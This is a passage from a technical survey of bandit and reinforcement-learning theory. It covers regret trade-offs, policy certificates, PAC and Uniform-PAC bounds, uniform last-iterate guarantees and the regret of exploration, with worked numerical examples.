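E[simple regret] × √(E[cumulative regret]) ≥ a positive constant.

An agent with a cumulative regret of √K has a simple regret of at least order K^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, its simple regret after 10,000 rounds is at least 0.1, compared with 0.01 for an agent that only explores.

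A two-armed version of their construction shows why. Each pull produces two outcomes, the reward in task one and the reward in task two. Arm 1 averages 0.5 on both. Arm 2 averages 0.4 on the first and either 0.5 − ε or 0.5 + ε on the second. To find out which, the agent has to pull arm 2 about 1/ε² times, losing an average of 0.1 per pull in task one. After m pulls, it still can't detect an ε smaller than about 1/√m, so it may choose the wrong arm for task two and lose about 1/√m per round. Its cumulative regret in task one is 0.1m, so its simple regret in task two shrinks only with the square root of that cumulative regret. In the original version of the problem, good arms for the first task are also good for the second, so the agent collects the relevant data without incurring extra regret.

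The remedy is to explore more than the first task requires. Xu and colleagues mix a standard bandit algorithm with random choices, made with probability α. Cumulative regret is then of order αK and simple regret of order 1/√(αK), leaving out logarithms and the numbers of contexts and arms. The best α depends on how long the second policy will be in use. If that is K′ rounds:

- For K up to K′^(2/3), the agent should explore all the time.
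- For K between K′^(2/3) and K′^(4/3), α should be about K′^(2/3)/K.
- For larger K, no extra exploration is needed.

For example, if the second task has a million rounds, the agent should explore in every round of the first task when that task has up to 10,000 rounds, and 10% of the time when it has 100,000. If the first task has more than 100 million rounds, the agent needs no extra exploration. These figures are rough because they ignore constants.

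Xu and colleagues also simulated both kinds of change, comparing plain UCB with UCB that chose at random 10% of the time. Plain UCB's average regret fell towards zero in the first task, but its simple regret stayed constant in the second. With random exploration, average regret stayed constant and simple regret went to zero. The simulations used problems similar to those in the proof, so they confirm that the conflict can occur but don't show how common it is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers the worst case and that some problems are much harder than others.

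Other learning goals also conflict with cumulative regret. *Learning Peer Influence Probabilities with Linear Contextual Bandits* (2025) considers an agent that must estimate how strongly people influence one another. If its regret grows at the optimal rate of √K, its estimation error falls no faster than K^(−1/4), and if the error falls at the optimal rate of K^(−1/2), regret is linear.

### Policy certificates

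Neither a regret bound nor a good average identifies which episodes will be bad, so Dann, Li and colleagues propose that the agent output a policy certificate before each episode. The certificate gives an interval for the expected reward of the policy the agent is about to use and an upper limit ε_k on that policy's regret. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certificates for all episodes are correct. A doctor or an operator can then step in before an episode with a high ε_k.

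Optimistic algorithms already do half of the necessary calculation. As described for UCB-VI, they compute a value V̂ that is at least as high as V⋆. The algorithm ORLC (optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates) adds a pessimistic calculation for the policy in use. It works backwards through the same estimated model, but subtracts an allowance for uncertainty at each step where the optimistic calculation adds one. The result, V̌, is at most the policy's true value. The certificate is the difference at the start state:

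Δ_k = V⋆ − V(π_k) ≤ V̂ − V̌ = ε_k.

Suppose that in a bandit, arm 1 has an average observed reward of 0.62 ± 0.05 and arm 2 has an average of 0.50 ± 0.20. The optimistic values are 0.67 and 0.70, so the agent pulls arm 2 and issues a certificate of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If more pulls shrink arm 2's margin to 0.15 and leave its average unchanged, the agent switches to arm 1 and issues a certificate of 0.67 − 0.57 = 0.10. If the true means are 0.6 and 0.5, the actual regrets are 0.1 for arm 2 and 0 for arm 1. Both certificates are too high, but the exploratory pull of arm 2 correctly has the higher one.

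An agent could trivially satisfy the correctness requirement by always announcing the maximum regret, H. Dann and colleagues therefore also require the certificates to shrink, by limiting either their sum or the number that exceed any given level. For ORLC, the number of certificates above ε is at most of order

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

leaving out logarithms and assuming the same transition probabilities at every step. In the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this is about 400,000 episodes for ε = 1, a tenth of the maximum regret. The lower values also make learning more efficient, because ORLC uses the distance between V̂ and V̌ to calculate tighter bonuses.

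One experiment tested certificates on a simulated problem with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, in which rewards depended on a context such as a customer's background. When the frequency of different contexts was changed after two million episodes, both regret and the certificates jumped. The correlation between the two was 0.94 over the whole experiment. In a contextual bandit with 40 arms it was 0.88, but the certificates gave many false alarms. When a certificate exceeded 0.2, the actual regret did too in only about 42% of cases.

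Certificates also have limits that better estimates would not remove. They cover expected reward, so they don't rule out a bad result in a single episode. On the two-armed bandit, even an agent with a perfect certificate of 0 gets no reward in 40% of rounds. Dann and colleagues suggest certificates for the risk of low rewards as future work. The guarantee also depends on the model being right. ORLC needs a finite number of states and actions, and the version for contexts assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the context. With probability up to δ, some certificates are wrong, and the agent has no way to identify them.

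Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate falls below the desired tolerance, and collecting more data otherwise. This is straightforward if the agent can practise in a simulator or a low-risk trial. It is harder in live use, because the certificate for an uncertain action shrinks only when someone tries that action. If an operator blocks every episode with a high certificate and substitutes a familiar policy, the agent never collects the data that would lower the certificate.

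## Counting bad episodes: PAC and Uniform-PAC guarantees

Most learning algorithms do not issue certificates. A more common kind of guarantee limits how many bad episodes an agent can have, however long it runs, without identifying them. For a chosen level ε, let

N_ε = the number of episodes k = 1, 2, 3, … (without end) in which Δ_k > ε.

If learners A, B and C continue their patterns forever, N_0.2 is 0 for A, 10 for B and infinite for C. At the lower level of 0.05, A's count is also infinite.

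An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) for given values of ε and δ if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

N_ε ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ)),

where F is a polynomial. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

Some papers use "PAC" for a different guarantee, which limits the number of episodes an agent needs before it can return a policy with regret of at most ε. Zamir and colleagues prove such a guarantee with a method that, like Jamieson's, trains several candidate policies and keeps the one that tests best. The agent may play any number of bad policies within the episode limit.

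In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann and colleagues use a graph of Δ_k against k to explain how N_ε relates to regret. Cumulative regret is the area under the graph, and N_ε is the number of episodes in which the graph is above ε. Over 100 episodes, learner A's graph is a rectangle 100 wide and 0.1 high, and B's is 10 wide and 1 high. Both areas are 10, but for ε = 0.2, only B's graph rises above ε.

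The counts at all levels together determine the area. If N_ε(K) is the count within the first K episodes, then

R(K) = ∫ N_ε(K) dε, with ε running from 0 to H.

This adds up the area in horizontal slices instead of vertical ones. B's count is 10 at every level up to 1, and A's is 100 at every level up to 0.1, so the integral is 10 for both. A PAC guarantee limits the width of the graph at a single height.

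### Low regret with endless bad episodes, and the reverse

Suppose a learner has regret 1 in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero in all others. There are 20 powers of two up to a million, so its cumulative regret after a million episodes is only 20. This growth is logarithmic, the best possible rate on a fixed bandit. But the bad episodes never end, so N_ε is infinite for every ε below 1. He, Zhou and Gu (2021) use a learner that errs in perfect-square episodes to make the same point in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*.

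A stricter regret bound would not rule out infinitely many bad episodes unless it stopped growing altogether. Dann and colleagues construct a learner for any bound that increases without limit, however slowly. It plays an optimal policy until the bound has risen by ε, plays one episode with a regret of ε, and repeats. They point out that in medicine, an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

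A PAC guarantee has the opposite weakness. A learner whose regret is ε/2 in every episode has N_ε = 0, so it satisfies any PAC bound at level ε, but it never improves. With ε = 0.1, its cumulative regret after a million episodes is 50,000, compared with 20 for the powers-of-two learner. This can happen in practice because many PAC algorithms are designed to stop learning once they have found a policy with regret below ε.

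Converting a PAC bound into a regret bound therefore gives a poor rate. Suppose that regret is at most 1 per episode and that the PAC bound is 1/ε². The worst learner that satisfies it loses 1 in each of the first 1/ε² episodes and ε in every episode after that:

R(K) = 1/ε² + ε(K − 1/ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and a million episodes, this is 10,000 + 9,900 = 19,900. A smaller ε increases the initial loss, and a larger one increases the later loss. The best ε for a given K is of order K^(−1/3), which makes both parts of order K^(2/3), but it has to be chosen in advance to suit K. For any fixed ε, regret eventually grows linearly, and in this example it exceeds a million after 100 million episodes.

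Conversely, a designer can turn a low-regret algorithm into a PAC algorithm, for example by applying online-to-batch conversion after a fixed number of episodes and using the chosen policy from then on. He et al. stress that this produces a new algorithm and does not show that the original one was PAC. The new algorithm also stops learning, so it may remain slightly suboptimal forever.

### Uniform-PAC

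Dann and colleagues proposed a guarantee that covers all levels at once. An algorithm is Uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

N_ε ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ)) for every ε > 0,

where F is again a polynomial. The algorithm doesn't receive ε as an input, and a single run must satisfy the bound at every level. Steier writes that an ordinary PAC algorithm can behave arbitrarily at levels other than its own. More precisely, this freedom exists only at lower levels, since an episode with regret above 2ε also has regret above ε and so already counts towards N_ε.

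The powers-of-two learner fails this test at every level below 1, and the learner that stays at ε/2 fails at every level below ε/2. Learner B passes because it has only ten bad episodes at any level.

Uniform-PAC has three consequences:

- **Convergence.** With probability at least 1 − δ, per-episode regret tends to zero. Only finitely many episodes exceed any given level, so Δ_k eventually stays below it.
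- **PAC at every level.** The same bound F applies to each ε separately.
- **High-probability regret of order √K.** This holds if F grows like 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

The regret bound follows from the horizontal slices. Suppose that N_ε is at most C/ε² for every ε. Within K episodes, the count also cannot exceed K, and the two limits are equal at ε = √(C/K). Below this height, the slices have a total area of at most K × √(C/K) = √(CK). Above it, the area is at most the integral of C/ε², which is also no more than √(CK). Therefore

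R(K) ≤ 2√(CK).

For C = 1 and a million episodes, this gives 2,000, about a tenth of the 19,900 that a PAC bound at the single level 0.01 allows. The bound also holds for all K at once.

*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows that a count of order ε^(−α) leads to regret of order K^(1−1/α), so a larger α gives a weaker rate. The paper's own algorithm has α = 7, which gives regret of order K^(6/7). Ignoring constants, K^(6/7) is about 139,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √K.

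Uniform-PAC does not limit when the bad episodes occur, as Dann and colleagues note in *Policy Certificates*. A learner that plays optimally except for a loss of 1 in episode one billion satisfies N_ε ≤ 1/ε² for every ε. The uniform last-iterate (ULI) guarantee is stronger in this respect because it bounds the regret of every episode.

### UBEV and its confidence widths

The first Uniform-PAC algorithm was UBEV (upper bounding the expected next state value), which Dann and colleagues introduced along with the definition. It is an optimistic algorithm that differs from UCB-VI mainly in the size of its bonus. For an action that the agent has taken n times in a given state and step, UBEV uses the width

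φ = √( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n ),

setting ln ln n to zero when n is below e. It adds φ to the estimated reward and φ times the number of remaining steps to the estimated value of the next state.

The UCB-VI bonus contains log K where UBEV has log log n. If K is the number of episodes so far, an action's bonus grows while the agent doesn't take it, because log K rises and n stays the same. Eventually the action looks best again and the agent tries it. This happens infinitely often for every action in every state that the agent keeps visiting, including clearly bad actions. If K is instead a total fixed in advance, the confidence statement covers only the first K episodes.

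UBEV's width for an action depends only on n, so it stays the same until the agent takes that action again. In a bandit, UBEV can therefore abandon a bad arm permanently. For example, with two arms and δ = 0.1, the width for an arm pulled 1,000 times stays at 0.099 until the next pull. A width of √(ln K / n) for the same arm would grow to 0.118 after a million rounds and 0.166 after a trillion.

The width must still be valid for every n, because UBEV never stops using new data. An ordinary confidence interval covers one sample size, and an agent that checks it repeatedly will eventually see an average outside it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest deviations of a running average shrink like √(log log n / n), so no width that holds for all n can shrink faster. Dann and colleagues prove finite-sample versions of this law whose total probability of failure over all n is at most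 δ. They note that a simpler width of order √(log n / n) would also be enough for Uniform-PAC, but it is larger. At n = 1 million, ln n is 13.8 and ln ln n is 2.6.

A counting argument then bounds N_ε. As with UCB-VI, an episode can have high regret only if its policy is likely to reach actions with few observations. Each such episode tends to add observations of those actions, so only a limited number of these episodes can occur.

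With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with regret above ε is at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) × min(1 + εS²A, S)

for every ε, leaving out logarithms. In the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this is 4 million episodes for ε = 1, a tenth of the maximum regret. The true guarantee is much looser, since the proof has a leading constant of 9,216 before logarithms. The corresponding regret bound is H²√(SAK) + H²S³A². No PAC algorithm can do better than order SAH³/ε² for small ε when transitions may differ between steps. UBEV's bound is larger than this by a factor of H once ε is below 1/(S²A), which is 0.0025 in the example.

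ORLC, the algorithm with policy certificates, later closed the remaining gap for problems with the same transitions at every step. Each certificate is an upper bound on an episode's regret, so the bound on the number of large certificates is also a Uniform-PAC bound. This bound matches the lower bound of SAH²/ε² for such problems, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is below about 1/(SH).

Dann and colleagues also compared UBEV with earlier optimistic algorithms on randomly generated MDPs with 3 actions, 10 steps and 5, 50 or 200 states. The transitions were random but concentrated on a few next states, and about 85% of the rewards were zero. All the algorithms were given the rewards and ran for up to 10 million episodes. UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCB-VI that differed essentially only in its confidence width. Some older PAC algorithms required so much data before each policy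 change that they would never have changed their policy, even with 5 states. The researchers therefore cut this requirement by a factor of 1,000 for two of them and a million for a third, which invalidated those algorithms' guarantees.

This supports the practical value of narrower widths. The published curves come from a single run, but runs with other random seeds gave qualitatively similar results. The curves show the expected reward of the current policy, so they measure learning speed. A finite experiment cannot confirm that bad episodes eventually stop.

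### Large state spaces

To avoid bounds that grow with S, He and colleagues assumed that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, and obtained the first Uniform-PAC bounds for such problems. OFUL, the standard algorithm for linear bandits, has the same defect as UCB-VI. Its confidence width contains the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the algorithm can keep returning to bad arms.

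The remedy is to sort observations into levels by how uncertain the agent was about the action it took. Level l holds observations whose uncertainty was greater than about 2^(−l). Every observation reduces the uncertainty within its level, so a level can hold only a limited number of them and its confidence width does not have to keep growing. The agent calculates an optimistic value from each level and uses the lowest. For bandits this gives a bound of d²/ε², and the algorithm FLUTE extends the method to MDPs.

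*Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) applies a similar division to nonlinear models. It describes the set of possible models by a measure of its size, d_K, and its eluder dimension, d_E. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the values at earlier inputs never determine the value at the next.

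Computation is a further obstacle. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) assumes only that the action values of every policy are linear in the features. Earlier algorithms for this setting either required intractable calculations or had to restart a simulator from chosen states. The new algorithm stops changing its policy in a state once it has enough data on the relevant actions there. The total rewards it recorded earlier then remain valid estimates for later policies, and the agent doesn't have to revisit the same states.

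The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Setting | Uniform-PAC bound on N_ε |
|---|---|---|
| UBEV, Dann and colleagues | Finite states, transitions may differ between steps | (SAH⁴/ε²) × min(1 + εS²A, S) |
| ORLC, Dann and colleagues | Finite states, same transitions at every step | SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε |
| FLUTE, He and colleagues | Rewards and transitions linear in d features | d³H⁵/ε² |
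| F-UPAC-VTR, Wu and colleagues | Nonlinear models of limited complexity | H³d_K d_E/ε² |
| Frozen Policy Iteration, Ke and colleagues | Action values linear in d features, deterministic transitions | d²H⁶/ε² |

With ten features and ten steps, the bounds for FLUTE and Frozen Policy Iteration are both 100 million episodes at ε = 1. Ke and colleagues give a version for a single level of ε with a bound of d²H⁴/ε², so covering all levels multiplies the bound by H². Their experiments on two simulated balancing tasks used the single-level version, so they did not test the uniform guarantee. The method requires deterministic transitions, although start states and rewards may be random. If transitions were random, one recorded episode would not show that the agent had enough data on all the states that could follow.

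*EUBRL* (2025) proves a single-level PAC bound of H²SA/ε² + HS²A/ε for a Bayesian algorithm in problems with finitely many states. The proof sets one of the algorithm's parameters according to ε, so the bound is not Uniform-PAC.

### Expected regret and randomised policies

UBEV can permanently abandon an action, and with probability up to δ it may abandon the best one. Its expected regret can therefore grow linearly, as can happen under any high-probability bound at a fixed δ. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound for small ε on all two-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1.

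The proof compares two bandits. In the first, arm 1 has a mean of 0.6 and arm 2 a mean of 0.5. A PAC bound at a level below 0.1 limits how often the agent pulls arm 2, say to at most 10 times with probability 0.9. The second bandit differs only in arm 2, which has a mean of 0.7 and is now the better arm. A pull of arm 2 gives no reward with probability 0.5 in the first bandit and 0.3 in the second, so this outcome is 0.6 times as likely in the second. A reward of 1 is more likely in the second. Any record with at most 10 pulls of arm 2 is therefore at least 0.6^10 times as probable in the second bandit as in the first.

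So in the second bandit, the probability that the agent never pulls the better arm more than ten times is at least 0.9 × 0.6^10, or about 0.005. In those runs it loses 0.1 in all but at most ten rounds, so expected regret keeps growing by at least about 0.0005 per round. For an agent that may pull arm 2 up to 450 times, the factor 0.6^450 is about 10^(−100), so this lower bound by itself would never matter in practice. It still rules out having both guarantees over an unlimited number of rounds.

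Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, found that the theorem only applies to deterministic policies. Its last step treats every pull of the worse arm as a round with a regret of 0.1, but a policy that picks that arm with probability p has a regret of only 0.1p. For example, an agent that knows the better arm but still picks the worse one with probability 1/k in round k will pull the worse arm infinitely often, yet its per-round regret exceeds 0.01 only in the first nine rounds. Randomised agents can therefore keep checking an arm without having infinitely many bad rounds.

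Thompson sampling, a widely used bandit algorithm, works this way. It keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. As evidence accumulates, it pulls the worse arms less often, but the chance of pulling them never reaches zero. Sukenik and Merlis prove that the expected value of N_ε is finite for every ε and, on a fixed bandit, grows like 1/ε up to a logarithmic factor. Thompson sampling also has near-optimal expected regret, so it combines two guarantees that a deterministic algorithm can't. By Markov's inequality, N_ε exceeds E[N_ε]/δ with probability at most δ. This is a finite PAC bound, but it grows with 1/δ, whereas the original definition requires growth with log(1/δ).

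If the expected count is finite at every level, per-episode regret also tends to zero with probability 1, whereas Uniform-PAC ensures this only with probability 1 − δ. Guaranteeing finite expected counts requires randomisation, because every deterministic algorithm has an infinite expected count on some bandit at some level.

Knowing ε in advance makes the task easier. Sukenik and Merlis give an algorithm that first eliminates arms that look bad, then mostly pulls the best remaining one, with occasional random choices. On a fixed bandit, its expected count grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. An algorithm that doesn't know ε and has low regret on every bandit must have a count of order 1/ε. These results are all for bandits, and they leave MDPs to future work.

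## Policy stability: late returns to bad policies

A Uniform-PAC bound permits a bad episode after a billion good ones. Policy stability rules this out by requiring that a learner stop returning to clearly worse policies once it has enough data to identify them.

Learners B and C have the same variance of Δ_k over 100 episodes, but only C keeps returning to a bad policy, so stability is different from low variance. It is also different from changing policy rarely. A learner that alternates between two optimal policies changes policy in every episode and is perfectly stable. One that seldom reconsiders its policy may keep a bad one for thousands of steps.

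Researchers measure stability in two ways. The uniform last-iterate (ULI) guarantee limits the regret of every episode. The regret of exploration allows for occasional returns to a worse policy and measures how much the learner loses during them.

### The ULI guarantee

The ULI guarantee comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm satisfies it for a given δ if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

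Δ_k ≤ F(δ, k) for every episode k,

where F is a polynomial in log(1/δ) multiplied by powers of log k and 1/k. The "last iterate" is the most recent policy, as opposed to an average over all policies so far. If F is 1/√k, for example, regret can be at most 0.1 in episode 100 and 0.01 in episode 10,000. A learner that plays optimally except for a loss of 1 in episode one billion exceeds this bound by a factor of about 32,000. The powers-of-two learner violates every bound that falls to zero.

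No bandit algorithm can guarantee a faster rate than 1/√k on all bandits. If F fell like 1/k^(0.5+α) for some positive α, summing it over K rounds would give cumulative regret of order K^(0.5−α), below the worst-case minimum of order √K. Liu and colleagues therefore call a guarantee near-optimal if F is of order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors.

Leaving out logarithms, a guarantee of C/√k has three consequences:

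- **Uniform-PAC.** Regret can exceed ε only while C/√k is above ε, so N_ε is at most C²/ε² for every ε. All of these episodes also come before episode C²/ε².
- **Low cumulative regret.** The sum of C/√k over K episodes is at most 2C√K.
- **An end to regret on a fixed bandit.** Once C/√k falls below the smallest gap g, the agent can only pull the best arm. Total regret then never exceeds 2C²/g, however long the agent continues.

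The last of these is consistent with the Lai–Robbins bound, under which regret must keep growing like log K, because that bound is about expected regret and the ULI guarantee may fail with probability δ.

The reverse is not true, since an algorithm can be near-optimal by the Uniform-PAC standard but not by the ULI standard. Liu and colleagues prove this with lil'UCB, an existing optimistic algorithm.

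### How elimination achieves it

An elimination algorithm keeps a list of active arms, pulls only those, and permanently removes an arm once its data show it to be worse than another. Liu and colleagues prove that several existing algorithms of this kind already had near-optimal ULI guarantees. The simplest is successive elimination, which pulls the active arms in turn. After n pulls of an arm, it takes the arm's average reward plus or minus

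w(n) = √( ln(4Nn²/δ) / 2n )

as a confidence interval, where N is the number of arms. It removes an arm when the arm's whole interval lies below another's. The proof has four steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true mean, for all arms and all values of n at once.
2. In that case the algorithm never removes the best arm. The upper end of its interval is at least its true mean, which is at least the lower end of any other arm's interval.
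3. The algorithm does remove any arm whose gap exceeds 4w(n). The two averages then differ by more than 2w(n), even if both are off by w(n) in the unhelpful direction, so the intervals no longer overlap.
4. By round k, the algorithm has pulled each active arm about k/N times or more. Any arm still active therefore has a gap of at most about 4w(k/N), which is of order √(N log(Nk/δ)/k).

On the bandit with means of 0.6 and 0.5, with δ = 0.1, the algorithm removes the worse arm after about 4,200 pulls of each arm if the observed averages equal the true means. Its regret is then about 420 and never increases again. If the averages understate the gap between the arms but stay within their intervals, removal takes up to about 19,300 pulls of each arm.

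This method incurs a lot of regret while it learns. Standard UCB uses a bonus of √(2 ln k / n), and according to Boone (2023), in *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits*, the number of times it pulls a worse arm with gap g approaches 2(ln k)/g² as k grows. In the example, that is 200 ln k pulls and a regret of 20 ln k, which takes more than a billion rounds to reach 420. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret at first, and suggest that anyone deploying a ULI algorithm in a high-stakes setting should try to identify when it starts to outperform them.

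Elimination can also be combined with other exploration methods. Liu and colleagues run an algorithm designed for adversarial bandits, in which an opponent may choose the rewards, and remove bad arms after each phase. They also extend elimination to infinitely many arms whose mean rewards are linear in d features, with a rate of √(d³/k) up to logarithmic factors.

### Why optimistic algorithms return late

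UCB has no uniform last-iterate (ULI) guarantee whose bound falls to zero, because the log k term in its exploration bonus keeps growing and makes it return to bad arms forever.

The bonus in lil'UCB avoids this problem. Like UBEV's, it depends only on the arm's own number of pulls:

U(n) = √( (ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n ).

The algorithm can therefore abandon a bad arm for good, but it may take extremely long to do so. Liu and colleagues consider two arms with fixed, noiseless rewards that differ by g. The algorithm doesn't know that there is no noise, so it still adds the bonuses. It pulls the worse arm when

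U(n₂) − g ≥ U(n₁),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pulls of the better and worse arm. The last pull of the worse arm comes when U(n₂) is only just above g, because one more pull takes it below g. The left-hand side is then tiny, at most of order g². The better arm's bonus must shrink to the same tiny size before the inequality holds, which takes at least about 1/g⁴ pulls. So at some round k of order 1/g⁴ or later, the algorithm still has a regret of g, which is at least of order k^(−1/4). A near-optimal guarantee would require k^(−1/2).

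The actual delay can be much longer than this lower limit. With g = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the formula for U gives 595 pulls of the worse arm in total. The 594th comes at about round 300 million and the last at about round 1.4 billion. Total regret is only 59.5, far below that of successive elimination. Yet the agent incurs a regret of 0.1 at a point when successive elimination guarantees at most about 0.001.

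Liu and colleagues state that the same lower bound applies to any optimistic algorithm with a bonus of similar form. They leave open whether lil'UCB has a ULI guarantee at a slower rate.

The two approaches collect evidence against a bad arm at different times. Successive elimination pulls the remaining arms equally often, so it makes nearly all its mistakes early. An optimistic algorithm pulls a bad-looking arm again only after the better arm's bonus has fallen far enough, and these waits grow longer as the worse arm's advantage in bonus shrinks.

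### Eliminating policies in an MDP

For MDPs with finitely many states, Liu and colleagues apply elimination to whole policies. Their algorithm starts with a list of every deterministic policy and works in phases. In each phase it does the following:

1. It explores using only policies still on the list. It replaces the task's rewards with artificial ones that are highest for rarely tried actions, and runs a version of UCB-VI on them.
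2. It uses the resulting estimates of the transition probabilities to calculate the value of every policy on the list under the real rewards, which it knows in advance.
3. It removes the policies whose estimated values are too low.

Since the agent explores only with policies that have survived so far, even its exploratory episodes become steadily better. All policies share one estimated model, so the agent doesn't have to test each separately. The number of policies enters the bound only through its logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret in episode k is at most of order

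√(S³AH⁵/k) × log(kSAH/δ).

The bound's dependence on k is near-optimal, but its other factors are large. In the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, ignoring the logarithm, the bound falls below the maximum regret of 10 after 4 million episodes and below 1 after 400 million. It implies a cumulative regret SH times, or 100 times, the best possible rate.

Computation is a more serious obstacle. The algorithm has to evaluate each of the A^(SH) deterministic policies individually, and the same problem has about 10^60 of them. Liu and colleagues say that the algorithm is not computationally efficient and suggest that eliminating single actions instead of whole policies might fix this. The result proves that near-optimal ULI is achievable in MDPs but does not provide a practical way to achieve it.

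### The price of never going back

Like UBEV, an elimination algorithm may permanently abandon the best arm, with probability up to δ, so its expected regret can grow linearly.

No algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret on all bandits and a ULI guarantee that falls to zero. Dann and colleagues prove that an agent has sublinear expected regret on all bandits only if it pulls every arm infinitely often with probability 1, whereas the ULI guarantee rules out each worse arm after some point. Randomisation lets Thompson sampling combine sublinear expected regret with finite PAC counts, but it doesn't remove this conflict. For bandits, Liu and colleagues measure the regret of the arm the agent actually pulls, so even a very unlikely pull of a bad arm counts in full when it happens.

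The conflict arises when learning has no set end date. A designer who knows the number of episodes K in advance can avoid it by setting δ to about 1/K, as is done when converting high-probability regret bounds into bounds on expected regret.

### Short and long returns

An agent with sublinear expected regret on all bandits must keep returning to worse arms, but these returns can be isolated or clustered. Boone studies this with the sliding regret, the highest regret in any window of W consecutive rounds far into the run. With two arms whose mean rewards differ by g, the sliding regret is at least g for every such agent, because the agent always returns to the worse arm eventually. It is at most gW, which is reached when the agent chooses the worse arm in every round of a window.

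Thompson sampling achieves the minimum sliding regret, because late in a run any window of fixed length contains at most one pull of the worse arm. UCB has the maximum, because it tends to pull the worse arm several times in a row, and streaks of any length keep occurring.

This happens because a lucky reward raises the arm's average by more than the extra pull lowers its bonus. Suppose UCB has pulled the worse arm in the example n times and tries it again late in the run. A reward of 1 raises the arm's average by about 0.5/n, while the extra pull lowers its bonus by only about 0.05/n. The arm's score goes up, so UCB pulls it again. A reward of 0 lowers the score by about 0.55/n in total and ends the streak, unless earlier rewards have built up a lead. By Boone's analysis, each return lasts at least about seven pulls on average, and Boone's simulations suggest that this kind of estimate is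 close to the true value.

Several other algorithms that pull the arm with the highest score behave the same way, including KL-UCB and IMED, whose expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound. An algorithm can therefore have optimal expected regret and the worst possible sliding regret. Boone points out that in a drug trial, a streak means that several patients in a row receive the worse drug. A patient who knew that a streak had begun could gain by waiting for it to end.

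### The regret of exploration

Streaks can be far longer in MDPs. Boone and Gaujal (2023), in *The Regret of Exploration and the Control of Bad Episodes*, introduced a measure of the reward lost during such streaks for problems in which the agent acts without restarts and tries to maximise its average reward per step. Papers on these problems use "episode" for a period in which the agent keeps one policy. We call such a period a "stretch" here to avoid confusion with runs of a task.

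Total regret is the sum of the gaps of the actions taken, where a gap is again the loss from taking an action once and behaving optimally afterwards. An exploration time is a step at which the agent drops a policy that is optimal from its current state and adopts one that may lead it to take a suboptimal action. If t_i is the i-th exploration time, the regret of exploration is

RegExp(W) = the upper limit, as i grows, of E[regret from step t_i to step t_i + W].

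For example, if every late return lasts 5 steps and adds 0.1 regret per step, RegExp(W) is about 0.5 for any window longer than 5 steps. If late returns last longer than every window, RegExp(W) grows in proportion to W, which is the worst possible rate.

### Why the doubling trick makes bad stretches longer

Most optimistic algorithms for these problems use the doubling trick to decide when to change policy. The agent keeps a policy until it has taken some action in some state twice as many times as it had when it adopted that policy. This saves computation, because finding a new optimistic policy takes most of the computation and the number of new policies grows only like log T over T steps.

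An agent that has tried a bad action 1,000 times must try it another 1,000 times before it can reconsider, unless the count of some other action doubles first. Under the same condition, the return after that takes 2,000 tries. Suppose that UCB uses the doubling trick to choose arms in the example bandit, which is an MDP with a single state, and that its averages equal the true means. After about 260,000 rounds, it returns to the worse arm for 2,048 rounds in a row. Its next return comes after about 1.07 billion rounds and lasts for 4,096.

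Total regret remains low because long returns are rare. After the second of these returns, the agent has pulled the worse arm 8,192 times in over a billion rounds, for a total regret of 819. But during both returns, regret over a window of 1,000 rounds reaches its maximum of 100.

*Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) proves that this happens in general. The result applies to recurrent MDPs, in which every policy keeps visiting all states, and to algorithms that have sublinear regret, require ever more visits before changing policy, and don't choose actions with vanishingly small probabilities. The regret of exploration of such an algorithm grows linearly in W whenever the MDP makes endless exploration necessary. The result covers UCRL2, by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, and KLUCRL, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to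 decide which MDPs are still plausible.

### The vanishing multiplicative rule

The 2023 paper's remedy was a performance test, in which the agent ends a stretch when the optimistic value of its current policy falls clearly below that of the best alternative. This makes the regret of exploration logarithmic, but the proof requires deterministic transitions. In its basic form, the test also requires the agent to solve the optimistic planning problem at every step.

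The 2025 paper replaces the test with a simpler change to the doubling trick. A stretch that began at step t_k ends when the number of visits to the current state and action exceeds

(1 + f(t_k)) × (the number at the start of the stretch),

where f shrinks towards zero over time. With f fixed at 1, this is essentially the doubling trick. Boone and Gaujal call the new version the vanishing multiplicative rule.

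The experiments mostly used f(t) = √(log t / t). On the example bandit, UCB has pulled the worse arm about 2,070 times when it returns to that arm after 260,000 rounds. Under this rule it can choose again after 15 more pulls, compared with about 2,070 under the doubling trick. After a billion rounds, it can choose again after a single pull.

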